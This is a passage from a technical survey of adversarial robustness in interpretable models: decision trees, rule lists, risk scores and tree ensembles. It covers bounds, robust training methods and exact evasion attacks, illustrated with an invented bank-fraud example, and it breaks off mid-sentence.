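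These limits may shift as solvers improve. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that the best MILP solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. But each extra level of a tree doubles the number of leaves, so even a large speed-up may allow only a few more levels.

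### A limit for models of any size

Some errors are unavoidable because an attacker can make an honest payment and a fraudulent one look the same. Suppose a model must classify six payments, three honest and three fraudulent, by amount alone, and anyone can change an amount by up to €100 in either direction. An honest payment and a fraudulent one conflict if their possible amounts overlap.

| Payment | Label | Possible amounts | Conflicts with |
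|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | honest | €200–400 | €450 |
| €400 | honest | €300–500 | €450 |
| €450 | fraud | €350–550 | €300 and €400 |
| €900 | honest | €800–1,000 | €1,000 |
| €1,000 | fraud | €900–1,100 | €900 |
| €1,500 | fraud | €1,400–1,600 | none |

The €400 and €450 payments can both become €425. A model must give every €425 payment the same label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong under attack. The €900 and €1,000 payments can also be changed to a common amount, so the model gets at least one of those wrong too. The two pairs share no payment, so the model makes at least two errors. The €300 payment also conflicts with the €450 one, but this doesn't force a third error, because misclassifying the €450 payment resolves both of its conflicts.

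Vos and Verwer therefore look for a maximum matching, the largest set of conflicting pairs in which no example appears twice. If it contains $M$ pairs among $n$ examples, then

$$\text{adversarial accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{M}{n} .$$

Here $M = 2$, so the limit is four out of six, or 67%. By Kőnig's theorem, a model of unlimited size can settle all the conflicts in any two-class problem by giving up exactly $M$ examples, so it can reach this limit on the given examples. In this case, the model could give up the €450 and €900 payments and classify the other four correctly wherever the attacker moves them.

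Ordinary training would produce a tree with thresholds at €425, €675 and €950. It would classify all six payments correctly, but under attack only the €300 and €1,500 payments would be safe from misclassification. The smallest possible tree, with a single split at €675, gets four right with or without an attack, and no model could do better under attack on these payments.

Letting only thieves alter their payments wouldn't raise the limit here. They could still change the €450 fraud to €400 and the €1,000 fraud to €900, making each identical to an honest payment.

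On real data, the limit shows whether an attack strength makes for a useful test. With features scaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no model can beat always predicting the more common class on a data set about blood donors. The same $\varepsilon$ leaves the limit unchanged on a data set about faults in printing cylinders. Vos and Verwer chose three strengths for each of their eight data sets, so that the limit lay a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its range.

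However, a high limit is only weak evidence that a model will work on new cases. Two examples conflict only if they are close in every feature, so conflicts become rare in data with many features. The limit can then be near 100% because a model of unlimited size could memorise each example, even if no rule learned from the data would work on new cases.

### Keeping the splits and changing the labels

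Matching can also improve a tree that is already trained. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling*, Vos and Verwer (2022) keep the tree's splits and choose the leaf labels that give the highest adversarial accuracy. Two examples from different classes conflict if the attacker can move both into the same leaf. Matching finds a largest set of examples without conflicts, which determines the best labels.

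In the ordinary tree for the six payments, the leaves are labelled honest, fraud, honest and fraud, from the smallest amounts to the largest. The €400 and €450 payments can each reach either of the first two leaves, and the €900 and €1,000 payments can each reach either of the last two. Relabelling makes the first two leaves honest and the last two fraud. This raises adversarial accuracy from two out of six to four out of six, but lowers ordinary accuracy from six out of six to four out of six. The splits at €425 and €950 now have the same label on both sides, so the bank can delete them and keep only the split at €675.

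Unlike the search for optimal splits, this calculation stays manageable as the data and the tree grow. In tests on ten data sets, relabelling significantly improved adversarial accuracy, even for some trees trained with a robust method. But it can't repair a tree if an attacker can easily change every feature that its splits use.

### How close greedy training comes

In theory, greedy training can fail completely. Suppose a payment is fraudulent if it is large and made at home, or small and made abroad, and that all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on amount alone leaves both sides half fraudulent, and so does splitting on country alone. Neither split alone improves a greedy method's score, although using both separates the classes perfectly. Vos and Verwer tested GROOT and TREANT on data with this kind of pattern. Neither found a good split, but ROCT found the best tree.

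Greedy training did much better on the real data sets. Vos and Verwer used a MaxSAT solver to find trees that were provably optimal on the training data, then compared GROOT's trees with them. GROOT's adversarial accuracy was usually within 5% of the optimum, so if the best tree got 80% right under attack, GROOT would usually get at least 76%. All but one of its trees reached at least 92% of the optimum, and the exception reached about 87%. The comparison covers mainly very shallow trees, because those were the ones the solver could prove optimal. GROOT's errors may add up in deeper trees, where it has more chances to choose a poor split.

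Vos and Verwer also compared TREANT, GROOT and six versions of ROCT on unseen test cases, giving each method 30 minutes per tree. The best average adversarial accuracy, .735, came from an MILP version of ROCT that started from GROOT's tree and tried to improve it. TREANT averaged .692, partly because it often ran out of time and they then replaced its tree with a constant prediction. GROOT and the other versions of ROCT fell between .714 and .729, so the best version beat GROOT by between 0.6 and 2.1 points, a modest gain given that the averages have standard errors of about 1.5 points.

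On some training sets, optimal trees with only one or two levels came close to the limit on robustness for models of any size, so a bank would gain almost no robustness there from a larger model.

### Breeding robust trees

A genetic algorithm also judges whole trees, without proving that any of them is the best. Ranzato and Zanella (2021), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, start with trees that have a single leaf and improve them over many generations. Their program, Meta-Silvae, gives each tree a score:

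$$0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{stability} .$$

Stability is the share of cases in which the attacker can't change the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. The program computes it exactly by finding every leaf the attacker can reach. The program copies the best tree unchanged into the next generation. It makes the others by picking pairs of trees, favouring those with high scores, and replacing a random branch of one with a branch of the other. It sometimes also adds or removes a split.

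The table compares single trees from Meta-Silvae with boosted ensembles that Maksym Andriushchenko and Matthias Hein trained for robustness in 2019. Attack strength is the most an attacker may change each feature, as a share of that feature's range.

| Data set | Attack strength | Leaves, single tree | Leaves, boosted ensemble | Adversarial accuracy, single tree | Adversarial accuracy, boosted ensemble |
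|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 33.3% | 4 | 80 | .891 | .934 |
| RNA sequences | 2.5% | 85 | 913 | .883 | .787 |
| Diabetes | 5% | 83 | 79 | .591 | .643 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 30.2% | 30 | 3,258 | .931 | .987 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 30.2% | 76 | 3,777 | .881 | .962 |

The breast cancer tree has only three splits, yet it classified all 137 test cases correctly. For 89% of them, an attacker who could shift every measurement by 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 could not change the classification. The other trees are also much smaller than the ensembles, except on the diabetes data, but few people would read a tree with 76 or 85 leaves.

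The diabetes tree isn't robust either. About 65% of the patients in that data set don't have diabetes, so always predicting "no diabetes" would beat the tree under attack and roughly match the ensemble. The formula still favours the tree because it weights ordinary accuracy nine times as heavily as stability.

Results also vary between runs. On the ionosphere data, Ranzato and Zanella ran the program 1,000 times with different random numbers. Half of the trees had a stability of at least 65%, but a quarter were below 30%. Most single trees took seconds to train, so a user can run the program several times and keep the tree that performs best on separate validation data.

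### Whether short rule lists are fragile

The results so far assume an attacker who can move each feature only a limited distance. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that small models are inherently fragile when an attacker can instead reverse a few yes/no answers. Their proof is for rule lists, which are trees where one branch of every split leads directly to a prediction.

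Suppose a bank applies this list to 50 honest and 50 fraudulent payments:

| Rule, in order | Prediction | Honest payments | Fraudulent payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer has used this shop before | legitimate | 30 | 5 |
| Otherwise, the card is outside its usual country | fraud | 4 | 40 |
| Everything else | legitimate | 16 | 5 |

The list classifies 86 payments correctly, but an attacker who can reverse one answer for each payment can reduce that to at most 30. The attacker can make the 45 frauds that got past the first rule appear to come from a regular customer of the shop, so the list passes them. The attacker can also make the 20 honest payments that got past that rule appear to come from abroad, so the list flags them.

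Hsu and colleagues prove that this happens to any such list in which each rule tests one feature and predicts the majority class of the examples it catches. If the first rule predicts "legitimate" and the list has a later rule that predicts fraud, one reversed answer per example raises the error rate by at least

$$\frac{n_+ - \bar n_+}{n} .$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of frauds, and $\bar n_+$ is the number of frauds that match a rule before the list's first fraud rule. In the example, the guaranteed loss is $(50-5)/100$, or 45 percentage points, and the actual loss is at least 56 points. If each rule can combine up to $l$ features, and the first fraud rule is in position $I$, the attacker may need up to $l + I - 1$ changes. With up to two features per rule and the first fraud rule in second place, the attacker may need up to three changes.

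The theorem assumes that the attacker can reverse any answer, for either class. If only thieves change their payments, the predictions for honest customers stay the same and the list gets 46 payments right, which is still worse than the 50 it would get right by passing every payment. A thief can escape by faking either the history with the shop or the country, so the list is safe only if both are hard to fake.

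The order of the rules also matters. Suppose the bank's list flags cards used abroad, then flags payments made within five minutes of the previous one, and passes everything else. The same argument works with the labels swapped, but the unavoidable errors are now honest payments that someone has altered to look suspicious. The argument doesn't show that any fraud must succeed, and a thief whose payment triggers both rules has to change both answers to get it passed.

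Hsu and colleagues conclude that balanced data are unlikely to permit a robust rule list. When fraud is rare, the loss of accuracy that the formula guarantees is small. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, the guaranteed loss is at most 0.2 percentage points. That loss could still include every fraudulent payment, so accuracy is a poor measure of the damage.

### Attacking the near-optimal trees

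Hsu and colleagues also tested whether sparse trees, meaning trees with few leaves, are this fragile in practice. They attacked every tree in a Rashomon set, which contains all the models of one kind that perform almost as well as the best one. For trees, they measure performance by the error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, so a tree $f$ belongs to the set if

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \cdot \text{leaves}(f) \;\le\; \text{best value} + \tau .$$

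In this experiment, $\lambda$ and the margin $\tau$ were both 0.01, so an extra leaf had to correct at least 1% of the predictions to improve a tree's score.

The name "Rashomon set" comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set for sparse trees on real data. The algorithm avoids building every possible tree by proving that large groups of them contain none that are good enough. In a related experiment that allowed trees one more level, the set for the COMPAS criminal records contained about 850,000 trees on average.

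The attack tests covered COMPAS, credit-card defaults and the FICO home-equity loans. The attacker could reverse one yes/no answer per person, chosen separately for each tree. Every tree lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy, except one tree on the credit-card data that the attack didn't affect. A single tree in an earlier comparison scored about 70% on the FICO data, so a loss of 60 points would leave it with about 10%.

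These figures overstate what people could do. Hsu and colleagues turned the numerical features into yes/no questions about thresholds, so reversing one answer can move someone across a threshold no matter how far they are from it. An L-infinity limit would prevent this. A reversed answer could even create an impossible person who is under 25 but not under 45. Defendants also can't change their age or erase past convictions from court records, and borrowers can change some parts of their credit history only slowly.

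The experiment still shows that each prediction depends on only a few answers, but it doesn't show that small size is the cause. It tested attacks only on sparse trees, so a larger tree might lose just as much.

### Choosing a robust tree from the set

*The Rashomon Set Has It All*, by Ethan Hsu and colleagues, compares the trees in Rashomon sets with models from methods designed for a single goal, such as fairness, stability, robustness or privacy. Across seven measures on high-stakes tabular data, the sets almost always contained a tree that did at least as well as the specialised methods.

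This is compatible with the attack results, because a tree can match the best specialised method and still be easy to evade if that method's models are easy to evade too. The comparison also treats each goal separately, so the most robust tree in a set may not be the fairest.

A bank could compute such a set once and then check every tree against its own threat model. Checking 100,000 trees with 16 leaves each against 1,000 payments takes 1.6 billion leaf comparisons, which an ordinary computer can handle. If investigators later discover that thieves can change a feature the bank had thought safe, the bank can repeat the check without training new trees. The bank should test the chosen tree on fresh data, because the best of 100,000 trees may have scored highest partly by luck.

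The set can also leave out the tree the bank needs. In tests by Chen and colleagues, robust training on diabetes data lowered ordinary accuracy by six points, so a set with a margin of one or two points would probably exclude the robust tree. The available thresholds also limit the choice of trees. In the main robustness experiment by Hsu and colleagues, the thresholds came from ordinary boosted trees, which are trained without considering an attacker, whereas GROOT also tries thresholds at the furthest values an attacker can reach.

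Another obstacle is that computing the Rashomon set still takes an immense amount of memory, even for sparse trees, according to *Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees*. A bank without this set can train one tree with GROOT in seconds, but has to retrain whenever its threat model changes.

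## When data allow a model that is small, accurate and robust

The matching limit in the previous section gives the best adversarial accuracy that any model can reach on a data set, but a model that reaches this limit might be too large to read. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) looked for properties of the data that guarantee a small, accurate and robust model. They proved that a gap between the classes does not guarantee that the model can be small. A stronger condition does, but it holds only by a tiny margin on most of the data sets they tested.

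### A gap between the classes

A data set is $r$-separated if any two examples $x$ and $x'$ with different labels differ by at least $2r$ in some feature:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \ge 2r .$$

An attacker who can change each feature by less than $r$ cannot make a fraudulent payment and an honest one look the same. The matching then contains no conflicts, so the limit on adversarial accuracy is 100%. Among the six payments in the previous section, the closest pair with different labels was €400 and €450, so $r$ is only €25, half the difference between them.

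A gap of fixed size between the classes does not guarantee that a small tree will be accurate if the features have no upper or lower limit. Moshkovitz and colleagues placed groups of four points along a falling diagonal, with two points of one class just above it and two of the other just below. A slanted line separates the classes perfectly, but a tree can only make vertical and horizontal cuts. Each cut divides the row of groups into two shorter rows in which the classes are still almost equal in number. If the row is long enough, any tree of a given size will therefore have close to 50% accuracy.

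They therefore assume that every feature lies between −1 and 1. With $d$ features, $r$-separated data then always allow a tree with no training errors and a depth of at most

$$\frac{6d}{r} .$$

To prove this, they place thresholds less than $2r$ apart on every feature. Two examples with different labels differ by at least $2r$ in at least one feature, so one of that feature's thresholds lies between them. A tree that tests every threshold of every feature therefore never puts the two in the same leaf.

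For ten features and $r = 0.5$, the bound is 120 levels. This is loose, since 30 questions would be enough, with thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on each feature. But those 30 questions divide the space into $4^{10}$ boxes, about a million.

Moshkovitz and colleagues add that this tree is robust on its training data, but robustness requires a finer grid. Suppose the only feature is −0.3 for an honest payment and 0.7 for a fraudulent one. An attacker who can change the feature by 0.49 can move either payment into the box between 0 and 0.5, so whatever label that box has, one of the two can be misclassified. Smaller boxes solve the problem if each empty box takes the label of the nearest example, but they make the tree even larger.

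Some data sets leave no way around a large tree. In parity data, every feature is −1 or 1, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Changing the label takes a move of 2 in some feature, so $r$ is 1, the largest value possible. Yet a tree that has checked all but one of the features still can't do better than guess, because the last feature decides the label. To reach an accuracy of $0.5 + \beta$, a tree needs a size of at least

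$$\beta \cdot 2^d .$$

With 20 features and an accuracy of 60%, that is about 105,000. In the previous section, GROOT and TREANT missed a two-feature version of this pattern that a tree with four leaves could solve. With 20 features, no small tree exists, so a better search would not help. Separation alone guarantees that an accurate and robust model exists, but the size of the smallest accurate and robust tree may grow exponentially with the number of features.

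### A weighted sum that separates the classes

The stronger condition is a linear margin. Let $y$ be 1 for a fraudulent payment and −1 for an honest one. The data have a margin of $\gamma$ (gamma) if there are weights $w_j$, whose absolute values add up to 1, such that every example satisfies

$$y\,(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d) \ge \gamma .$$

Reversing the sign of each feature that has a negative weight makes that weight positive, so the sum in brackets is a weighted average of the features. The averages of a fraudulent payment and an honest one differ by at least $2\gamma$, so at least one feature must differ by that much. Data with a margin of $\gamma$ are therefore $r$-separated with $r = \gamma$. Parity data have no linear margin.

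If a weighted vote among yes-or-no questions classifies every case correctly with a margin, at least one of those questions must beat chance on its own. Suppose a payment is fraudulent exactly when at least two of three warning signs are present. If each sign has a weight of one third, the right answer always wins by at least one third of the total weight, which is the margin. At least two of the three signs are right for every payment, so six payments give at least 12 right answers out of 18. One of the signs must therefore be right for at least four of the six payments, compared with an average of three for random guessing.

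The general proof works the same way. Pick a feature at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then pick a threshold at random between −1 and 1. The chance that "is this feature at least this threshold?" gives the right label for an example is

$$\frac{1 + y\,(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)}{2} \ \ge\ \frac{1+\gamma}{2} .$$

If a randomly chosen question is right this often on average, at least one question is right at least as often. With a margin of 0.2, some question is right at least 60% of the time. This remains true if some examples count more than others. The best question doesn't have to use the feature with the largest weight, since even a feature with a weight of zero can predict the label perfectly.

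In 1999, Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour proved that CART-type algorithms can build an accurate tree out of such small advantages. If the tree may misclassify a share $q$ of cases, its size is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{O(1/\gamma^2)} .$$

The number of features does not appear in this formula, although it affects how many training examples the algorithm needs. The tree may still be enormous. If the unknown constant is 1 and $q$ is 5%, the bound on the tree's size is 160,000 for a margin of 0.5 and a 33-digit number for a margin of 0.2. The theorem helps explain why CART works with many features, but it does not guarantee a tree small enough to read.

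Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) build on this result in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* to study trees that pass difficult cases on to a black box. They proved that if the black box is equally accurate everywhere, a tree grown first with CART, with the leaves that pass cases on chosen afterwards, performs at most about 12.5 percentage points worse than the ideal tree. On 15 real data sets, this shortcut was on average within 0.6 points of a near-exact search.

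Even when the data have a wide margin, a CART tree can be fragile at its root, because crossing the first threshold leads to the other half of the tree, which can be a completely different model. In the fraud tree from the first section, a thief who cuts the €410 payment to €399 avoids the question about the country.

### Building a risk score instead

A risk score asks the same questions about every case. Drawn as a tree, a score with ten conditions could have 1,024 leaves, but written as a table it has ten rows. This one classifies all twenty invented payments from the first section correctly, flagging a payment at 2 points or more:

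| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Fewer than five minutes since the previous payment | 2 |
| Amount above €400 | 1 |
| Card outside its usual country | 1 |

It is no harder to evade than the tree, though. The €410 payment abroad gets 2 points but would get only 1 at €399.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' algorithm, BBM-RS, chooses conditions that leave room for such changes. The name combines "risk score" with boost-by-majority, a boosting method that Yoav Freund published in 1995. The algorithm has four steps:

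1. Move every training example towards the other class, by subtracting $\tau$ (tau) from each feature of a fraudulent payment and adding $\tau$ to each feature of an honest one.
2. Give more weight to the examples on which the vote of the conditions chosen so far is still close.
3. Find the condition of the form "this feature is at least this threshold" that is right most often under these weights, and add a point for it.
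4. Repeat the second and third steps up to $T$ times, then flag a payment if it meets at least half of the conditions.

The same condition can win several rounds and earn several points. Other boosting methods give conditions fractional weights, which are harder to add up by hand. On data with a margin of $\gamma$, the number of rounds needed for an error rate of $q$ is

$$T = O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/q)}{\gamma^2}\right) .$$

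With the constant again set to 1 and $q$ to 5%, that comes to about 12 conditions for a margin of 0.5 and 75 for a margin of 0.2. According to UCSD ML's blog post about the work, *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, the running time grows almost in proportion to the amount of data when the margin and target accuracy are fixed.

One of the resulting models predicts whether a bank's customer will open an account after a marketing call. It gives 4 points if the bank has called the customer before, and another 4 if an indicator of employment is below −1. It adds 2 points each for a customer aged 75 or over, a successful previous call and a call in the first quarter. If the total is more than 7, the model predicts that the customer will open an account.

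BBM-RS models are monotone, which means that raising a feature's value can add points but never remove them. Raising a value therefore can't change a prediction from fraud to legitimate. Developers of malware detectors use the same property against attackers who can only add to a file. The fraud tree is not monotone, since it flags a €300 payment made at home two minutes after the previous one but passes a €500 payment made in the same circumstances.

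The shifted training data are useful because the model is monotonic. Suppose a fraudulent payment scores 0.6 on amount and 0.5 on speed, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The algorithm trains on a payment with 0.5 and 0.4 instead. If the finished model flags that payment, it also flags every payment with values at least as high. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.1 can't get below 0.5 and 0.4, so this one check covers every such attack. The argument fails for models that aren't monotonic. For example, a rule that flagged only amounts between 0.45 and 0.55 would catch the shifted payment but miss the original.

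Making the model robust reduces the margin, because a shift of $\tau$ can lower it from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - \tau$. Moshkovitz and colleagues' theorem uses a shift of $\gamma/2$, so the model withstands changes of up to $\gamma/2$ per feature, but the bound on its size is four times as large as it would be without the shift.

### How separated real data are

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked these conditions on 13 public data sets, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. In eight of them, no two examples with different labels were nearly identical. The worst case was a version of the COMPAS criminal records with 12 yes/no features. It includes 852 men with identical records, of whom 542 reoffended within two years and 310 did not, so any model gets at least 310 of them wrong. They had to remove 32% of the examples to separate that data set. By the matching argument, no model could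 classify more than 68% of the original examples correctly, even with no attacker. An ordinary tree classified 67% of test cases correctly.

Making the data linearly separable required removing about 7% more of the examples on average. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the assumption is approximately correct for these data sets, but most of the margins were very small. Six were below 0.001, and on spam email the margin was 0.000002, so the theorem covers only changes of up to a millionth of a feature's range. Only four data sets had margins above 0.1, and nearly all of their features were yes/no answers, for which a change of 0.1 has no meaning. A different linear classifier might have given larger margins.

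### The comparison with trees

BBM-RS can run on data that do not meet the conditions, but without the guarantee. Moshkovitz and colleagues compared it with ordinary trees, Chen and colleagues' robust trees, and LCPA, an earlier method for learning accurate risk scores. They set both $\tau$ and the attack strength for the robust trees to 0.05. In the table, "size" is the number of splits or conditions, and "smallest change" is the average change needed to alter a correct prediction. Each cell gives the ordinary tree, the robust tree and BBM-RS, in that order.

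| Data set | Size | Accuracy | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 20.3 / 13.6 / 9.5 | .76 / .79 / .82 | .23 / .31 / .32 |
| Ionosphere | 11.3 / 8.6 / 6.8 | .89 / .92 / .86 | .15 / .25 / .28 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 / 27.9 / 2.1 | .74 / .73 / .65 | .08 / .08 / .15 |
| Spambase | 153.9 / 72.3 / 5.6 | .92 / .87 / .79 | .00 / .04 / .05 |
| Car evaluation | 59.3 / 28.2 / 8.7 | .97 / .96 / .77 | .50 / .50 / .50 |
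| Adult (income) | 414.2 / 287.9 / 6.0 | .83 / .83 / .81 | .50 / .50 / .50 |

BBM-RS gave the smallest model on nine of the 13 data sets and the most robust on 11, though it tied for most robust on six of those. Its accuracy was the highest or within three points of the highest on nine data sets. On heart disease, it beat both kinds of tree on all three measures.

On car evaluation, however, BBM-RS was wrong in 23% of cases and the ordinary tree in only 3%. A linear rule fits 96% of that data set, but the margin is only 0.003. The theorem therefore guarantees a question that is right 50.15% of the time, but the program stops when no question is right more than 51% of the time. On diabetes, BBM-RS did no better than always predicting the more common class, and a model that has learned almost nothing is easy to keep small and hard to evade.

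The results for different values of $\tau$ need the same caution. On spam email, raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.25 cut the average number of conditions from 22.5 to 2.3 and raised the smallest change from .006 to .33, but it also lowered accuracy. Moshkovitz and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability and robustness go together. By their own formula, however, a larger shift should require more conditions, because it leaves a narrower margin. The model probably shrank because the shifted classes overlapped and the program soon found no more useful conditions to add.

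The robust trees had fewer splits than the ordinary ones on 11 of the 13 data sets. This may be because a split that the attacker can undo doesn't improve the score, so a robust algorithm is less likely to add it. But six of the data sets have only yes/no features, whose values can't be altered by a change of 0.05. Robust training should make no difference on those six, yet the robust trees were smaller on five of them. Other differences between the two programs must explain that, and they may explain part of the reduction elsewhere. Among the seven data sets with at least one numerical feature, the robust trees were smaller on six, and they had about half as many splits on spam email and breast cancer.

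### Why yes/no data look safe

The trees for COMPAS and the FICO home-equity loans scored .50 for robustness in this test, the highest value in the comparison. But Hsu and colleagues measured change differently, and when they attacked sparse trees on versions of the same data, nearly every tree lost at least 60 points of accuracy.

Software stores "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1 and puts the threshold halfway between them. An L-infinity perturbation smaller than 0.5 can't change any answer, so every tree is perfectly robust. One just over 0.5 can change every answer at once, so the attacker can reach any leaf, and any tree that uses both labels has an adversarial accuracy of zero. Hsu and colleagues considered an attacker between these extremes, who could reverse one answer per person.

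| What the attacker can do to yes/no features | Effect on a tree |
|---|---|
| Change every feature by up to 0.4 | None |
| Reverse one answer | A loss of at least 60 points for nearly every sparse tree tested |
| Change every feature by up to 0.6 | No correct predictions if the tree uses both labels |

Converting numbers into yes/no answers can make a model look robust without making it harder to evade. If a bank records only whether a payment is above €400, as 1 or 0, payments of €410 and €900 are both 0.5 from the tree's threshold, but a thief could still disguise the first by spending €10 less. A bank should therefore decide how much it assumes an attacker can change, in euros and minutes, before converting the data.

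The same problem affects the comparison between risk scores and trees. LCPA's scores were less robust than ordinary trees on ten of the 13 data sets, including all six with only yes/no features. The robustness measurement allowed an attacker to change yes/no answers by a fraction, which is impossible for a real feature such as whether someone has a criminal record. Because LCPA adds up weighted feature values, fractional changes to many answers add up too.

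### Later theory

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies more generally when a shallow tree can imitate a complicated rule. Given a fixed set of simple tests that the tree may use, the paper proves that there are only three possibilities. In the first, no tree can imitate the rule closely, however deep it is. In the second, a tree can, but no single limit on depth works for all data. In the third, one fixed depth is enough for any data and any desired accuracy.

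Suppose the rule is whether a point lies inside a circle, and each question asks on which side of a straight line the point falls. A tree can't imitate the circle if all its lines must run in the same direction. It can if the lines may run in any direction, but it needs more of them the closer the data lie to the circle's edge. If there is an empty ring around the circle, a polygon with a fixed number of sides fits inside the ring, so a fixed depth is enough. As in Moshkovitz and colleagues' work, a gap limits the depth, but the tree may still be too deep to read. For parity on 20 features, the depth is 20. Bressan and colleagues did not study robustness or how to find the tree.

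Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can learn a robust rule of any non-trivial kind from examples with yes/no features. This holds even if the attacker can flip only one feature, because the attacker may be able to create inputs that never appear in training. The researchers therefore assume that flipping one feature changes how common an input is by at most a fixed factor. An algorithm can then learn rules such as "flag the payment if all of these conditions hold" that withstand an attacker who can flip about $\log n$ of the $n$ features, or around ten out of 1,000.

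*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) extended this to decision lists, another name for rule lists. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the intuition for lists in which each rule tests one feature. If a learned list rarely disagrees with the true one, the first several rules of each must be consistent with the other's. The two lists can then disagree only about inputs that match none of those rules, and an attacker who can reverse only a few answers can seldom turn an input into one of these.

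This result is compatible with the theorem that one reversed answer can defeat a short rule list, because the two define an error differently. Hsu and colleagues assume that a changed input keeps its original label. Gourdeau and colleagues count an error only if the model disagrees with the true rule about the changed input. Hsu and colleagues' definition suits fraud, because a disguised fraudulent payment is still fraudulent. Gourdeau and colleagues' definition suits a patient whose blood pressure has really changed, because the patient's risk may have changed too. The positive result for decision lists therefore doesn't show that they resist disguised payments.

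The assumption about the data is also hard to meet. It requires every combination of answers to be possible, which rules out using both "under 25" and "under 45" as features.

In the 2022 paper, Gourdeau and colleagues also proved that the number of examples needed for learning grows exponentially with the number of answers the attacker can reverse, almost quadrupling with each additional answer. Suppose the attacker can reverse ten answers, and the true rule flags a payment only if 20 particular conditions all hold, each of which is true half the time. Only about one random payment in a million meets all 20, so a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none and can't show which 20 conditions matter. But a typical payment already meets about ten of them, so the attacker can often reverse the rest and produce the kind of payment that the sample lacked.

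An algorithm can avoid the assumption about the data if it can have its current rule checked. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), the algorithm can query whether the rule is correct for every input near a given example, and it receives a counterexample if the rule is not. Algorithms can then learn rules that require several conditions to hold, whatever the distribution of the data, and the number of examples and queries they need grows only in proportion to the number of features. For a bank, this would mean paying investigators to look for ways past the current rule, starting from real payments.

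## Forests and boosted trees: harder to evade, harder to explain

A small tree or risk score gives up some accuracy so that people can read it. Teams that want more accuracy usually turn to a tree ensemble, which is harder to read. An ensemble is also harder to evade in one sense, because finding the best attack takes far more computing than for a single tree. But when researchers have found that attack, it has often needed only a tiny change to the input.

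### From four answers to four hundred

An analyst can explain a decision by a tree of depth four by listing the results of at most four tests. A boosted ensemble of 100 such trees applies up to 400 tests to each payment. Each tree adds a positive or negative number to a total, so no single test determines the outcome. Reading the trees one at a time doesn't help much, because each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

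Reading the whole model is much harder. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, give an example with two trees that have six leaves between them. The trees compare each of two features with two thresholds, which divides each axis into three intervals and the space into nine regions, each of which can have its own total. A hundred trees of depth four have up to 1,600 leaves and 1,500 splits. If the splits compare each of 30 features with 50 thresholds, they create $51^{30}$ regions, or about $10^{51}$.

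### Why the best attack is hard to compute

An attacker can check every leaf of a single tree, but evading an ensemble requires finding a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single payment can reach. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that it is NP-hard to find any input to which an ensemble assigns a given label, let alone the nearest one.

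The proof turns a well-known type of logic puzzle into an ensemble. Suppose a puzzle has 13 conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition becomes a tree with three splits, one for each letter. The leaf where the condition fails scores −13, and the other leaves score 1. An input that meets all 13 conditions therefore scores 13 in total, but one that breaks any condition scores at most $12 - 13 = -1$. Anyone who could quickly find an input with a positive score could quickly solve the puzzle, and nobody knows a quick method that solves all such puzzles.

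The proof concerns the worst case, and the ensembles that ordinary training produces may be easier to attack.

### The exact attack on two small trees

Kantchelian and colleagues find the best attack with mixed-integer linear programming, which ROCT uses to choose a tree. Here the trees are fixed, and the solver chooses the changed input. Take two invented trees that score payments:

- Tree 1: Is the amount below €400?
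  - Yes: **−3** (leaf 1)
  - No: **+2** (leaf 2)
- Tree 2: Have fewer than ten minutes passed since the last payment?
  - Yes: **+2** (leaf 3)
  - No: Is the amount below €600?
    - Yes: **−3** (leaf 4)
    - No: **−1** (leaf 5)

The ensemble flags a payment if its total score is above zero. A thief plans a €700 payment six minutes after the previous one, and the planned payment scores $2 + 2 = 4$.

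The program has a yes/no variable for each question. $p_1$ is 1 if the changed amount is below €400, $p_2$ is 1 if it is below €600, and $p_3$ is 1 if the changed time is under ten minutes. The variables $l_1$ to $l_5$ show which leaves the payment reaches. The constraints are

$$p_1 \le p_2$$

$$l_1 = p_1 = 1 - l_2$$

$$l_3 = p_3 = 1 - (l_4 + l_5)$$

$$l_4 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_5$$

$$-3l_1 + 2l_2 + 2l_3 - 3l_4 - l_5 \le 0 .$$

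The first line rules out an amount that is below €400 but not below €600. The next two make each tree's first split send the payment to the correct side. The fourth does the same for the second split in tree 2, but uses inequalities because the payment may never reach that split. The last line requires the ensemble to pass the payment.

The solver then minimises the size of the change. With the scales from the first section (€2,000 and 60 minutes), the L-infinity distance is the smallest $b$ that satisfies

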